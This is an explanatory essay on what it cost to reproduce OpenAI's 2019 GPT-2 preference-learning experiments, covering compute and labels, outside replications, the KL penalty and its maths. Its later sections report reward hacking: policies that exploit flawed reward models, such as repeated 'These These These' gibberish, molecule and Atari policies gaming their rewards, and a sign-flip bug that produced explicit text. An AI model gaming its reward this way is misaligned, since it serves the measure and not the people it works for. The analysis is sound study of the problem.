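In 2017 the cost of an Atari run was split about evenly between compute and human feedback, and the split seems similar here. At an ordinary reading speed, a person needs about half a minute to read a passage from a novel with four continuations, and more than two minutes to read a long post with four summaries. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 style comparisons would cost about $300, and 60,000 summary comparisons about $17,000. OpenAI presumably paid more, because it hired the labelers through a company that discarded the work of unreliable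 ones. So labels probably cost more than compute for a single summarization run, as the data-and-access reading would suggest, though with an inefficient program compute could cost nearly as much.

### One run and many runs

Research requires more than one training run. For each of the two summarization datasets, Ziegler and colleagues reported five policies trained by reinforcement learning. Three used different amounts of online labels, one used offline labels, and one started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. Ten runs would take eight V100s about two weeks at a quarter of peak speed, more than three months in the ten-day scenario, and about eight months if running time grew in proportion to model size. Renting the GPUs would cost about $10,000, $77,000 or $187,000, respectively. The style experiments also needed at least ten runs, but those would take 2 to 12 days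 and cost $1,500 to $9,000.

The published runs are only the ones that worked well enough to report. The researchers also tried several times to share parameters, searched for settings for each task, and tracked down bugs. The main runs could have used more training. In a test with the small model and a known reward, the policy was still well short of the best possible result after 2 million episodes, and longer training closed most of the gap.

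The Hugging Face reproduction shows how a tiny detail can use up many runs. When the researchers rewrote the program in PyTorch, a newer software library than the one OpenAI had used, the policy changed too quickly at the start of training. They traced this to Adam, which divides by a running average and adds a very small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The two libraries add that constant at different points in the calculation. In an early test, the PyTorch version moved the policy about six times as far as OpenAI's version. The difference hardly affected results with the 124-million-parameter model, but it caused large spikes in KL with GPT-2 XL, the largest version. Anyone who had tested only the small model could have missed the problem, and would then have had to look for it in the more expensive runs.

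Small models make it practical to repeat training runs. The Hugging Face team compared its program with OpenAI's on ten random seeds for each style task. At four and a half hours per run, 20 runs would take less than four days on a machine with eight V100s.

Pretraining is therefore the only single stage that probably exceeded modest compute, and a small group could avoid it by downloading a trained model. Even ten runs of fine-tuning GPT-2 on a style were well within the limit. A group with efficient code and eight good GPUs could afford one summarization run, though it would have cost roughly 40 times the $25 that an Atari run cost in 2017, and possibly several hundred times. The full set of summarization experiments exceeded the limit, because even the most favorable estimate is two weeks of uninterrupted training with no failed runs.

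## What researchers outside OpenAI had in late 2019

A small group could skip pretraining only if someone had released a suitable model, and OpenAI released one a month before it published its preference experiment. OpenAI had initially withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 because it worried about misuse, such as mass-produced misleading text. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019, the 355-million one in May and the 774-million one in August. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

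By September, anyone could download a GPT-2 of the size used in the experiment. Until August, the largest version available to outsiders had less than half as many parameters, which was a handicap but perhaps not a severe one. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The scores suggest that the August release gave outsiders text nearly as credible as the largest version's, though they don't measure how well a model learns from comparisons.

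### Rebuilding GPT-2 on borrowed machines

Other laboratories were also cautious about releasing their models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar text generator. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model HAIM. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 themselves.

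Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the spring of 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. The training took about a week on a 512-core pod of TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), which Google lent him through its TensorFlow Research Cloud. When he ran short of compute, he told the staff, and they usually gave him more. He had planned to publish the model in July but decided against it. In his *Addendum*, he wrote that releasing it would have had less impact than releasing OpenAI's original anyway.

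*OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, rebuilt GPT-2. They adapted Grover's code, changed few of its settings, and got results close to OpenAI's on most datasets. Google provided the cloud compute, which they valued at about $50,000. They published their 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI released its own.

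Even the smallest GPT-2 was a large job to train from scratch. In *Part 1* (2020) of a pair of blog posts, another outsider described training it on a 128-core TPU pod, again from Google's program. After an eighth of OpenAI's training steps, the model reached a perplexity of 21, compared with 17 for the original. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is hesitating between at each step, so lower is better.)

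All three rebuilds needed far more than modest compute. OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000 according to a later reconstruction, based on 32 TPU chips running for seven days at $8 an hour each. Training the largest GPT-2 would cost about $63,000 at Amazon's price for eight V100s, using the rough estimate of twenty passes through the training text. The two figures are fairly close and support the compute reading's premise that a small group could not have paid for pretraining at that scale. The obstacle was cost rather than expertise, since students managed the work once Google had lent them the machines.

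### What OpenAI's code left out

OpenAI released much less of the preference experiment than it had of GPT-2. The public code and the tuned models published with it were limited to the smallest GPT-2. The code also worked only offline. Ziegler and colleagues had used online labels for their best summaries, so anyone who wanted to repeat those runs had to build a system to gather labels during training.

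OpenAI released some of its human labels but no tool for collecting new ones. In its instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI describes the label format as simple. Each entry contains a prompt and the competing outputs, all written as lists of token numbers, and the number of the preferred output. A researcher working alone would also have to write a program to produce these entries, though that is not hard.

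The labels also came from runs of the 774-million-parameter model, which was larger than the one the code trained. Outsiders could still use them, because a reward model can learn from text by any writer. But a reward model trained only on the larger model's text may score the smaller policy's clumsier text less reliably.

### What labels cost

OpenAI got its labels from Scale AI, a company that pays people to annotate data. Ziegler and colleagues wrote instructions and labeled about 100 examples themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, who then answered a large number of questions. When several of them agreed on an answer, Scale kept the question as a test. It mixed these tests with the real questions it gave its freelancers and dropped freelancers who did badly on the tests.

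The reported label counts exclude answers to test questions and the discarded work of bad labelers. In a short training run, these extra labels could "easily dominate" the number the researchers used, though they added only a modest amount in longer runs. OpenAI could spread the cost of screening over several tasks by keeping its good workers, but a small group running a single 5,000-label experiment would have had to pay the full cost for that experiment alone.

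Evaluation also required human judgments. For each comparison between two sources of summaries, three people judged each of 1,024 pairs. The researchers reported 22 such comparisons, which took about 67,600 judgments in total. That is more than the 60,000 labels used for the policies trained with the most human data.

Ziegler and colleagues did not say what they paid for ratings. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher who had tried the method, estimated the cost by assuming two ratings a minute at $10 an hour, or about eight cents per rating. At that price, 5,000 style comparisons would cost about $420 and 60,000 summary comparisons $5,000.

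The estimate for summaries is almost certainly too low. At a little over two minutes per comparison, which is closer to ordinary reading speed, 60,000 comparisons would cost about $23,000 in wages, before screening and Scale's fee. The ten summarization runs used up to 450,000 labels in total, which would cost about $175,000. The real total was probably smaller, since some runs could share labels. Even so, the labels for the full set of summarization experiments may have been as far beyond a small group's budget as the compute was.

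### Two graphics cards and 7,400 ratings

Gwern saved the labelers' wages by doing the rating himself. He had already trained GPT-2 to write poetry and folk tunes, and between November 2019 and January 2020 he used OpenAI's code to try to improve them. He had two GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, which people mostly buy for video games. To fit the training into their memory, he used the smallest GPT-2 and reduced the batch for each policy update from 512 texts to 18. He also wrote his own rating program and removed the code's links to OpenAI's online storage.

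He gave up on poetry after a few rounds because the poems took too long to judge and each was flawed in its own way. Correcting these flaws would have required knowledge of the world that a reward model was unlikely to learn from comparisons. Tunes looked easier because one of their main faults was repetition. He used ABC notation, which writes music as ordinary characters, so GPT-2 could handle a tune like any other text.

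At first, every tune scored −1, OpenAI's fixed penalty for an output without a period in the right place. ABC tunes rarely contain periods, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Gwern had read about the rule in the paper but missed what it meant for music until he reread the paper to work out why the reward model was so wrong. He then removed the rule from the code, so it cannot explain what happened later.

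He went through about 23 rounds of training and rating. For each comparison, he listened to about ten seconds of two tunes and picked the better one. He was often too tired to continue after an hour and about 200 comparisons. In total, he spent more than 40 hours on 7,429 ratings. He entered each tie as two ratings, one win for each tune, so the number of comparisons was somewhat lower. A script added about 18,000 ratings for pairs in which a tune was unplayable or contained a known fault. By the end, a round of policy training took up to a day and often ended with the policy repeating the same few notes.

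In a final blind test, he compared tunes from the last policy with tunes from the model he had started with. He preferred the last policy's tune in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44% (he gives the figure as 46%). If the two models had been equally good, a result at least this far from half would turn up about one time in ten. The result is therefore no evidence that the training had helped, and it makes a large improvement very unlikely. Cleaning up GPT-2's training music, by contrast, had made an immediate difference.

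Gwern thought the most likely reason was that he had too few ratings, since OpenAI had used up to 60,000 for summaries. OpenAI had needed only 5,000 for a style, which casts some doubt on this explanation. But each of OpenAI's ratings was a choice among four outputs, which can convey two bits of information, while each of Gwern's was a choice between two, which can convey only one. His 7,400 ratings could therefore convey at most about three quarters as much information as 5,000 of OpenAI's could.

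Gwern's comparisons may also have been less informative because he compared unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI's labelers compared different continuations of the same passage. Two outputs with the same beginning differ in fewer ways, so it is easier to learn why a person preferred one of them. Gwern likened this to running an experiment on identical twins rather than on random people.

He also suspected the automatic ratings, which made up about 70% of his data and may have taught the reward model to spot broken notation instead of good music. Another possible cause was the learning rates, which he had set by intuition. The reward model usually took less than an hour to train, so he could have tried a few hundred combinations of settings in those three months, even on his two GPUs.

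A hobbyist ran the whole method many times, but his compute limited what he could try. One run of 8,000 updates, or about 144,000 tunes, took 30 hours. At that speed, processing the 2 million texts that OpenAI used would have taken more than two weeks. His small batches probably made the updates noisier, which may have contributed to the collapses. A larger model would not have fitted on his GPUs with reasonably sized batches.

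More GPUs would not have given him more ratings, though, and faster training against a poor reward model may only have exposed its faults sooner. In hindsight, he would have asked the public for help. Players of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure based on GPT-2, took more than 100 million turns within two months of its launch. A few thousand visitors rating a dozen pairs each would have given him several times as much data. His failure fits the data-and-access reading better than the compute reading, but it is not strong evidence because he changed too many things at once.

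### What the same work costs now

A hobbyist can now afford to pretrain a model like GPT-2. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) describes training the smallest GPT-2 on eight A100 GPUs with Andrej Karpathy's program llm.c. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025) describes a rebuild on GPUs rented from Runpod, which was chosen for its low prices on "hobbyist grade" hardware.

By January 2026, nanochat, another open-source program, could train a model that scored higher than the original GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. Training took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost about $73. Nanochat's developer calculated that the cost had fallen from the original $43,000 by a factor of about 600, or a factor of 2.5 each year. The new model is not a copy of GPT-2, and some of the saving comes from better training methods rather than cheaper chips.

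The nanochat run cost about $3 an hour per H100, which can do roughly as many low-precision operations per second as eight V100s. This gives a rough present-day price for the 2019 fine-tuning. If an H100 were as efficient as the V100s in the earlier estimates, a style run with the smallest GPT-2 would take 45 minutes to four and a half hours and cost $2 to $14. With the 774-million-parameter model, a style run would cost $15 to $85 and a summarization run $100 to $1,800. These prices are about a tenth of those on Amazon's V100s.

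People now also write such training programs as an exercise. One hobbyist built a PPO trainer from scratch and used donated GPU time to train GPT-2 to write more positive film reviews. A ready-made classifier supplied the reward, so the project needed no labelers.

Learning from people's judgments still takes as many hours of human work as it did in 2019. At two comparisons a minute, collecting 5,000 labels for a style task takes about 42 hours. At $10 an hour, that labor costs at least 30 times as much as fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on the task.

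## Learning a style from 5,000 comparisons

The two style tasks needed the fewest human comparisons in the 2019 experiment and were the most successful. Ziegler and colleagues had the policy add 24 tokens to short excerpts from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. For the cheerful task, labelers picked the "most positive and happy" of four continuations, considering the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events. Their instructions were to reject sexually explicit or offensive text even if its tone was positive. For the descriptive task, labelers considered only physical details and picked the continuation that gave the strongest sense of how the scene looked, sounded or smelled.

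In one excerpt, three people walk up to a senior constable at the counter of a police station. The original GPT-2 continued with people introducing themselves or asking for an officer. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the policy made the constable smile in all three random samples in the paper. In another excerpt, a nervous traveler checks whether anyone is following her. The original model mostly wrote dialogue, while the policy trained for description wrote about moonlight, a sword strapped to her back and a wrinkled nose.

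The labelers' instructions did not ask whether a continuation was well written or fitted the story. The researchers left that to the KL penalty.

### How the researchers measured success

To compare two models, the researchers generated two continuations from each model for each of 1,024 excerpts not used in training. Three labelers each picked the best of the four continuations, and the model the majority favored won that excerpt. Two equally good models would each win about half the excerpts. The figures below are the shares won by the policy trained on 5,000 offline labels.

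| Opponent | Cheerful | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on a review-sentiment classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Policy trained on 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

With 1,024 excerpts, two equally good policies would usually each win within about three percentage points of 50% of the comparisons. The last two rows are therefore consistent with no difference, so neither using four times as many labels nor collecting labels during training clearly helped.

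That margin accounts only for the random choice of excerpts. Ziegler and colleagues printed no error bars because they expected most of the variation to come from differences between training runs, which they had not measured. They had seen one sign of this variation when a descriptive policy trained on 2,500 labels did badly, which they attributed to chance in the reinforcement learning rather than to the number of labels. (For the cheerful task, 2,500 labels were enough.) If chance can spoil a run, it can also hide a moderate benefit from 20,000 labels, but it is much less likely to explain a win rate of 88%.

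A more serious weakness is that the labelers who judged the final policies came from the same group that had trained them. Suppose hurried labelers had picked any continuation in which somebody smiled. The reward model would have learned to score smiles highly, the policy would have learned to write them, and the same labelers would then have preferred its continuations. The 88% would look the same whether the policy had learned happiness or smiling, and the example of the policeman at the counter doesn't show which it learned. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the policy fits the labelers' choices.

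Judges who had not worked on the training data would have made a better test. The researchers often judged outputs themselves during the project, but they were uneasy about publishing ratings of their own models, so they printed samples instead. The lack of independent judges matters less here than it would for a summary, because a reader can see everything relevant to the mood of a short passage, and what ordinary readers call happy is close to what the researchers wanted.

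### A program in place of the labelers

Before paying for human labels, the researchers tested the method with a small classifier in place of human judges, so they knew the reward function exactly. They trained the classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. It had six layers, which would mean about 19 million parameters in a standard design, not counting token embeddings. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. A text rated 90% likely to be positive scored 2.2, and one rated 99% likely scored 4.6.

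Whenever the method called for a human choice, the program instead picked the continuation that the classifier scored highest. The reward model had to learn which text the classifier scored highly from these choices alone, without access to the scores. The researchers also trained policies directly on the scores. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy trained with the reward model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the scores. Early in training, using the reward model sometimes sped up learning, as Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017.

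This design needs no new human labels because Amazon's customers had already rated the reviews. A person making two comparisons a minute would need 500 hours to make 60,000, and repeating the experiment with five random seeds could take five times as long. The program labels comparisons immediately and always consistently. All the experiments used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, so a small group could have run them.

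A known reward also makes it possible to calculate how well the best policy could do. If $r_s$ is the classifier's score and $\beta$ the price of moving away from the original model $\rho$, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r_s(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words, it takes the original model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring texts. With $\beta = 0.5$, a text that scores one point more than an equally likely alternative becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. The researchers estimated the best possible reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and weighting them this way. The estimate requires too many samples when the policy is allowed to move far from the original model, because most of the weight then falls on texts the original model almost never generates. With human labelers, $r_s$ is unknown, so the best possible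 reward can't be estimated this way.

The simulated labeler had to make more comparisons than the human labelers, even though it made no mistakes, probably because the two experiments had different goals. With the simulated labeler, the policy had to score almost as high as if it had trained on the reward directly, while the human labelers only had to prefer it to the original GPT-2. Five thousand comparisons were therefore enough for a clear change of style, but they may not have captured everything the labelers cared about.

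Training with a simulated labeler can show whether the method works, but not whether the reward is the right one. Human judges preferred the human-trained policy to the one trained on the classifier's scores in 77% of excerpts. Part of the gap is probably due to product reviews and novels expressing happiness differently. The test also favored the human-trained policy because the judges came from the same group that had trained it.

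### Why so few labels were enough

A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, so 5,000 choices convey at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about the size of a long paragraph of plain text. That seems far too little to teach a network English, let alone what cheerful English looks like. The usual explanation for why the labels were enough is that GPT-2 had already learned to represent mood during pretraining, and the labels only had to indicate which of the things it represented to reward.

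The best early evidence for this came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favorable. They then froze the network and fitted a simple classifier that took a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The classifier judged whether sentences from film reviews were favorable with 91.8% accuracy. The previous record, set by a combination of 30 models, was 90.2%.

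It also needed few labels. According to OpenAI's post on this work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it matched an earlier network trained on 6,920 labeled sentences using only 11, and matched the 30-model combination using 232.

One unit followed sentiment so closely that a simple cutoff on its value classified 92.3% of longer film reviews correctly, against 92.9% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed this unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly favorable or unfavorable reviews. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) later showed that classification still worked without the unit, and that 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. The network had apparently spread information about sentiment over many units. That fits the pretraining explanation just as well, since a few labels can still pick out a pattern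 that many units share.

Ziegler and colleagues cited this result to suggest why the style tasks needed so little data. The parallel is imperfect because Radford and colleagues trained their classifier on labeled sentences, whereas the 2019 reward model learned from comparisons, and because descriptiveness is a different quality from sentiment. Radford and colleagues also found that their network did worse on text unlike product reviews, and they thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review. GPT-2 was trained on much more varied text from the web, which may have helped it with both styles.

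Another possible reason is that cheerfulness is easy to recognize. On a set of almost 600,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, Radford and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy, but a classifier that used only common words and short phrases reached 95.6%, so these evidently convey much of the sentiment. The pretrained network needed fewer labels, though, and was already close to its final accuracy after about ten examples. So the task may have been easy, and pretraining may also have reduced the number of labels needed.

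The policy did not have to change much either. The target of 10 nats for cheerful continuations means that a typical continuation became about 22,000 times as likely as under the original model, but over 24 tokens that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token. The 6-nat target for descriptive continuations works out to about 1.3 per token. GPT-2 could already produce details like a smiling policeman, and training made them more frequent.

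The number of comparisons needed is not always 5,000. Gwern's tunes did not improve with a larger number of ratings. The choice of outputs to compare also matters. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), selecting pairs by a statistical criterion made better use of a fixed number of labels than other methods did. The experiments included film reviews and used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers random samples.

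### Whether it took GPT-2

Most of the lesson had a precedent in a smaller model, Radford and colleagues' network, which had roughly 82 million parameters and trained for about a month on four Titan X GPUs. That is longer than modest compute allows, but it didn't require a cluster. The training took around $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, assuming six operations per parameter for each of about 33 billion characters. That is about half the estimate for one GPT-2 summarization run, and less than 2% of the estimate for pretraining the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with twenty passes through its text.

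A patient small group could therefore have shown in 2017 that a network trained on enough text can learn to recognize sentiment from a dozen labels, and that researchers can then steer what it writes. Christiano and colleagues showed that same year that several hundred comparisons could teach a robot a backflip. Nobody had yet combined the two, and there was no precedent for descriptive writing. A group that tried it with Radford and colleagues' network would also have had to work with product reviews or spend another month training on novels.

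Hugging Face's reproduction tested both style tasks on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its learning curves, which show how the reward model's score changes during training, were nearly identical to those of OpenAI's original program. This match is good evidence that the new program performs the same calculation, which was vwxyzjn's stated aim in the repository. The results also show that the smaller model can learn a reward from those comparisons and train a policy to increase it.

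But matching curves cannot show that people would find the text more cheerful, because the score comes from the reward model. If that model rewarded the wrong thing, both programs would raise the same misleading score. Hugging Face reported no new human judgments of the text. Because the labels came from the larger model's samples, the reproduction also does not test whether people could have labeled the smaller model's writing equally well. The team also had to replace some lost or corrupted data and used the lower KL target of 6 nats for both styles.

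The experiment with the simulated labeler fills part of this gap. In it, the small GPT-2 wrote the texts that the program compared, and the classifier that defined the reward also measured the result. The hobbyist who trained GPT-2 on film reviews with donated GPU time offers a little more support. The hobbyist used the same settings for four sizes of GPT-2, and the smaller models earned higher rewards. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the hobbyist trained each size only once, with settings not adapted to the larger models, and used a classifier's score directly as the reward. It does suggest that the smallest GPT-2 was large enough to learn a tone.

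The policy has to write readable text, and the reward model has to represent mood well enough to learn the labelers' preference from a few thousand choices. Neither obviously requires 774 million parameters, but both probably require pretraining on a lot of text, at least if labels are scarce. The 10,000-bit argument doesn't quite prove that pretraining is necessary, because the backflip reward model also had several thousand parameters and learned from at most 900 bits. However, its input was a robot's position and movement rather than English prose.

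A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same 5,000 comparisons, one starting from GPT-2 and the other from random numbers, and see which better predicts new human choices. Ziegler and colleagues did not report such a test. They reasonably assumed that a reward model had to understand language beforehand, but for a style as simple as cheerfulness, a list of happy words might have predicted human choices fairly well.

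## Exploiting the reward model, the KL penalty and the sign-flip bug

The cheerful policy kept writing readable English because the KL penalty held it close to GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy without the penalty, using the Amazon review classifier as the reward. They printed its continuations of three excerpts, in which a woman loves a man for his generosity, somebody is scolded about an outfit, and a speaker wonders whether a man was really on a plane that exploded. The policy continued all three with the same words: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

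The average score was about +8.0, so the classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. It had been trained on real reviews, in which words like "easily" and "instantly" are presumably often praise, but those reviews included no examples showing that a mere string of such words isn't praise. This is reward-model exploitation, although the classifier was trained on labeled reviews rather than comparisons.

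The lack of variety has the same cause. If one string scores higher than any other after every excerpt, a policy trained only on the score gains nothing by writing anything else.

### Why variety was not enough

The usual remedy for repetition in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many outputs. Ziegler and colleagues tried one with a target of 30 nats, which over 24 tokens is roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among three or four options for each token. The continuations became more varied and now included the names Liam and Chloe, the phrase "Love this ride" and the word ending "prisingly". But they were still gibberish, and the average score was again about +8.0.

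The KL penalty works better because it contains an entropy bonus and something more. If $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, then

$$\text{KL}(\pi,\rho) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \rho(y\mid x)\right]$$

The last term is large when the policy writes text that the original model $\rho$ would hardly ever write. Without it, all strings of tokens count as equally natural. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can form about $10^{113}$ strings of 24 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a policy can produce extremely varied text without ever writing a sentence.

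### Deriving the best policy

Ziegler and colleagues stated without proof that the best possible policy is proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gave a short proof.

For a single prompt, training tries to make the following average as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

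Now define a candidate for the best policy:

$$p(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{\rho(y)}$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the first formula, $\rho$ cancels out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

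The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $p$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore $p$.

As Korbak and colleagues pointed out, this means that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also trains the model to imitate a particular distribution, which researchers choose only indirectly, by setting the reward and $\beta$. With a very large $\beta$, this distribution is almost the same as the original model's. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the output with the highest score, however unlikely it was under the original model.

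### An example with three outputs

Suppose the original model can continue a prompt in only three ways. It writes something pleasant with probability 0.600, something nasty with probability 0.399 and nonsense with probability 0.001. The reward model gives the pleasant text a score of 1 and the nasty text −1, which is what people would want. It gives the nonsense a 3 by mistake, because it has never scored anything like it.

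With $\beta = 0.5$, the pleasant text gets a weight of $0.600 \times e^{2} = 4.43$, the nasty text $0.399 \times e^{-2} = 0.05$ and the nonsense $0.001 \times e^{6} = 0.40$. Dividing each weight by the total of 4.89 gives probabilities of about 0.91, 0.01 and 0.08. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$. Its last column assumes that people would really give the nonsense a −3.

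| $\beta$ | Pleasant | Nasty | Nonsense | Average learned reward | Average real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.082 | 0.011 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.082 | 1.14 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.433 | 0.000 | 0.567 | 2.13 | −1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the learned reward but lowers the real reward. The nasty text almost disappears, but the nonsense becomes more common. The nonsense starts out 600 times less likely than the pleasant text, but its learned reward is two points higher, so it becomes more likely than the pleasant text once $e^{2/\beta}$ exceeds 600, at $\beta$ below about 0.31.

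Real gibberish is much less likely than one in a thousand, because its probability shrinks with each token. If GPT-2 assigned each of 24 gibberish tokens a probability of 1 in 10,000, a policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of 221 nats from the original model. Even with $\beta = 0.1$, the deduction would be 22 points, far more than the 8 points from the classifier, so a modest penalty is enough to keep gibberish out.

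The KL penalty is much weaker against faults that GPT-2 already has. It depends on how unlikely a text is under the original model, regardless of the text's quality, so a policy incurs only a small penalty for writing more of something that model often writes, such as a summary copied from its source.

### The sign-flip bug

The KL penalty does not measure the quality of text, which mattered most when the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganizing their code. Training then favored the text that labelers liked least. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but "the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". The resulting model produced text with negative sentiment, but still in natural language.

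This account is only a few sentences long and includes no code, and it is puzzling if one takes it literally. If the bug had reversed each sign once, the policy would have been trained on $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$. It would have gained reward by writing text that GPT-2 considers unlikely, and the result should have been gibberish. The controller that adjusts $\beta$ could not have corrected this, because it multiplies $\beta$ by a number between 0.98 and 1.02 at each step and so never changes its sign. The account makes sense if the program reversed the sign of the whole reward, including the penalty, and also reversed the penalty separately. The two reversals of the penalty would then cancel out, leaving

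$$R_\text{bug}(x,y) = -r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Whatever the code looked like, this is the net effect that the researchers described.

In the example with three outputs, the bug changes the rewards to −1 for the pleasant text, 1 for the nasty text and −3 for the nonsense. With $\beta = 0.5$, the nasty text gets a probability of about 0.97 and the pleasant text gets nearly all the rest. The nonsense gets almost none, because its reward is low and it was already unlikely. The KL penalty favors natural language equally whether the text is nasty or pleasant.

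The labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as "strongly negative", so the reward model learned to give it very low scores, which the bug turned into very high ones. The policy soon wrote nothing but explicit text, no matter how innocent the excerpt. Without those instructions, the same bug might only have produced gloomy stories.

The sign-flip bug was an error in how the program used the reward model's scores. It was not reward-model exploitation, because the reward model was right about what people would reject. More and better labels can repair a faulty reward model, but here they would have trained the policy more accurately to write the text people would rate worst.

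The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production after seeing a defect. That would help only with online data collection, because nobody is there to stop an offline run. An automatic check could stop a run when the reward model's average score falls well below zero, the average for the original model, as long as the check uses the score from before the faulty line of code changes it.

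### Earlier failures in smaller systems

Researchers had already seen high-scoring nonsense in much smaller networks. The network that Jaques and colleagues trained on melodies had one layer of 100 cells, or roughly 60,000 parameters in a standard design, about 13,000 times fewer than the GPT-2 in the preference experiment. For comparison, they trained a version on the rules of music theory alone, with no penalty for moving away from the original network. The original network gave this version's notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what it would give to notes picked at random from the 38 options. The networks trained with a penalty stayed closer to what they had learned from real songs, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's.

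In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a network to write chemical formulas for possible drugs. A program rewarded molecules that were valid, easy to make and had other desirable properties. The network learned to score well by writing "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, "CCCCC...". The researchers then added deductions for formulas that were too short or had too many carbon atoms in a row. The improved network still tended to write simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Its average score on one measure of how drug-like its molecules were fell from 0.678 to 0.417, while its scores on other measures rose.

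These failures happened even with a penalty for diverging from the original network, partly because that network already assigned carbon a high probability. The reward was a hand-written formula, so the experiment is a precedent for exploiting a flawed reward and for using a KL penalty, but not for learning the reward from people.

There was also a warning from summarization, which is closer to GPT-2's tasks. In 2017, Paulus and others trained a summarizer with reinforcement learning on ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues quote the Paulus team's conclusion that optimizing for a single measure like ROUGE "can be detrimental to the model quality". A summary can share many words with a reference summary and still be unpleasant to read.

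The Atari experiments are the closest precedent because their reward models learned from comparisons. These networks were tiny compared with language models, with four layers of 16 image filters each followed by a layer of 64 units. Ibarz and colleagues suggested that policies could exploit them because a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. A 10-point clip beats a 9-point clip just as it beats a clip with no points, so a reward model can easily get the size of a reward wrong. The models also predicted the timing of rewards imprecisely. Their totals over 1,000 steps generally matched the true score better than their totals over 25 steps, and in some games a policy could exploit the difference.

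Lasting exploitation occurred only when the researchers froze the reward model. With fresh labels during training, performance sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when many labels were wrong. Human labelers got 5% to 10% of the labels wrong. Mistakes at this rate made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few labels are informative.

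Some failures came from what the labelers wanted to teach. In Pong and Breakout, they gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring points. The policy could then sometimes benefit from letting the ball drop, because it could get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. New labels from the same people would not have fixed either problem.

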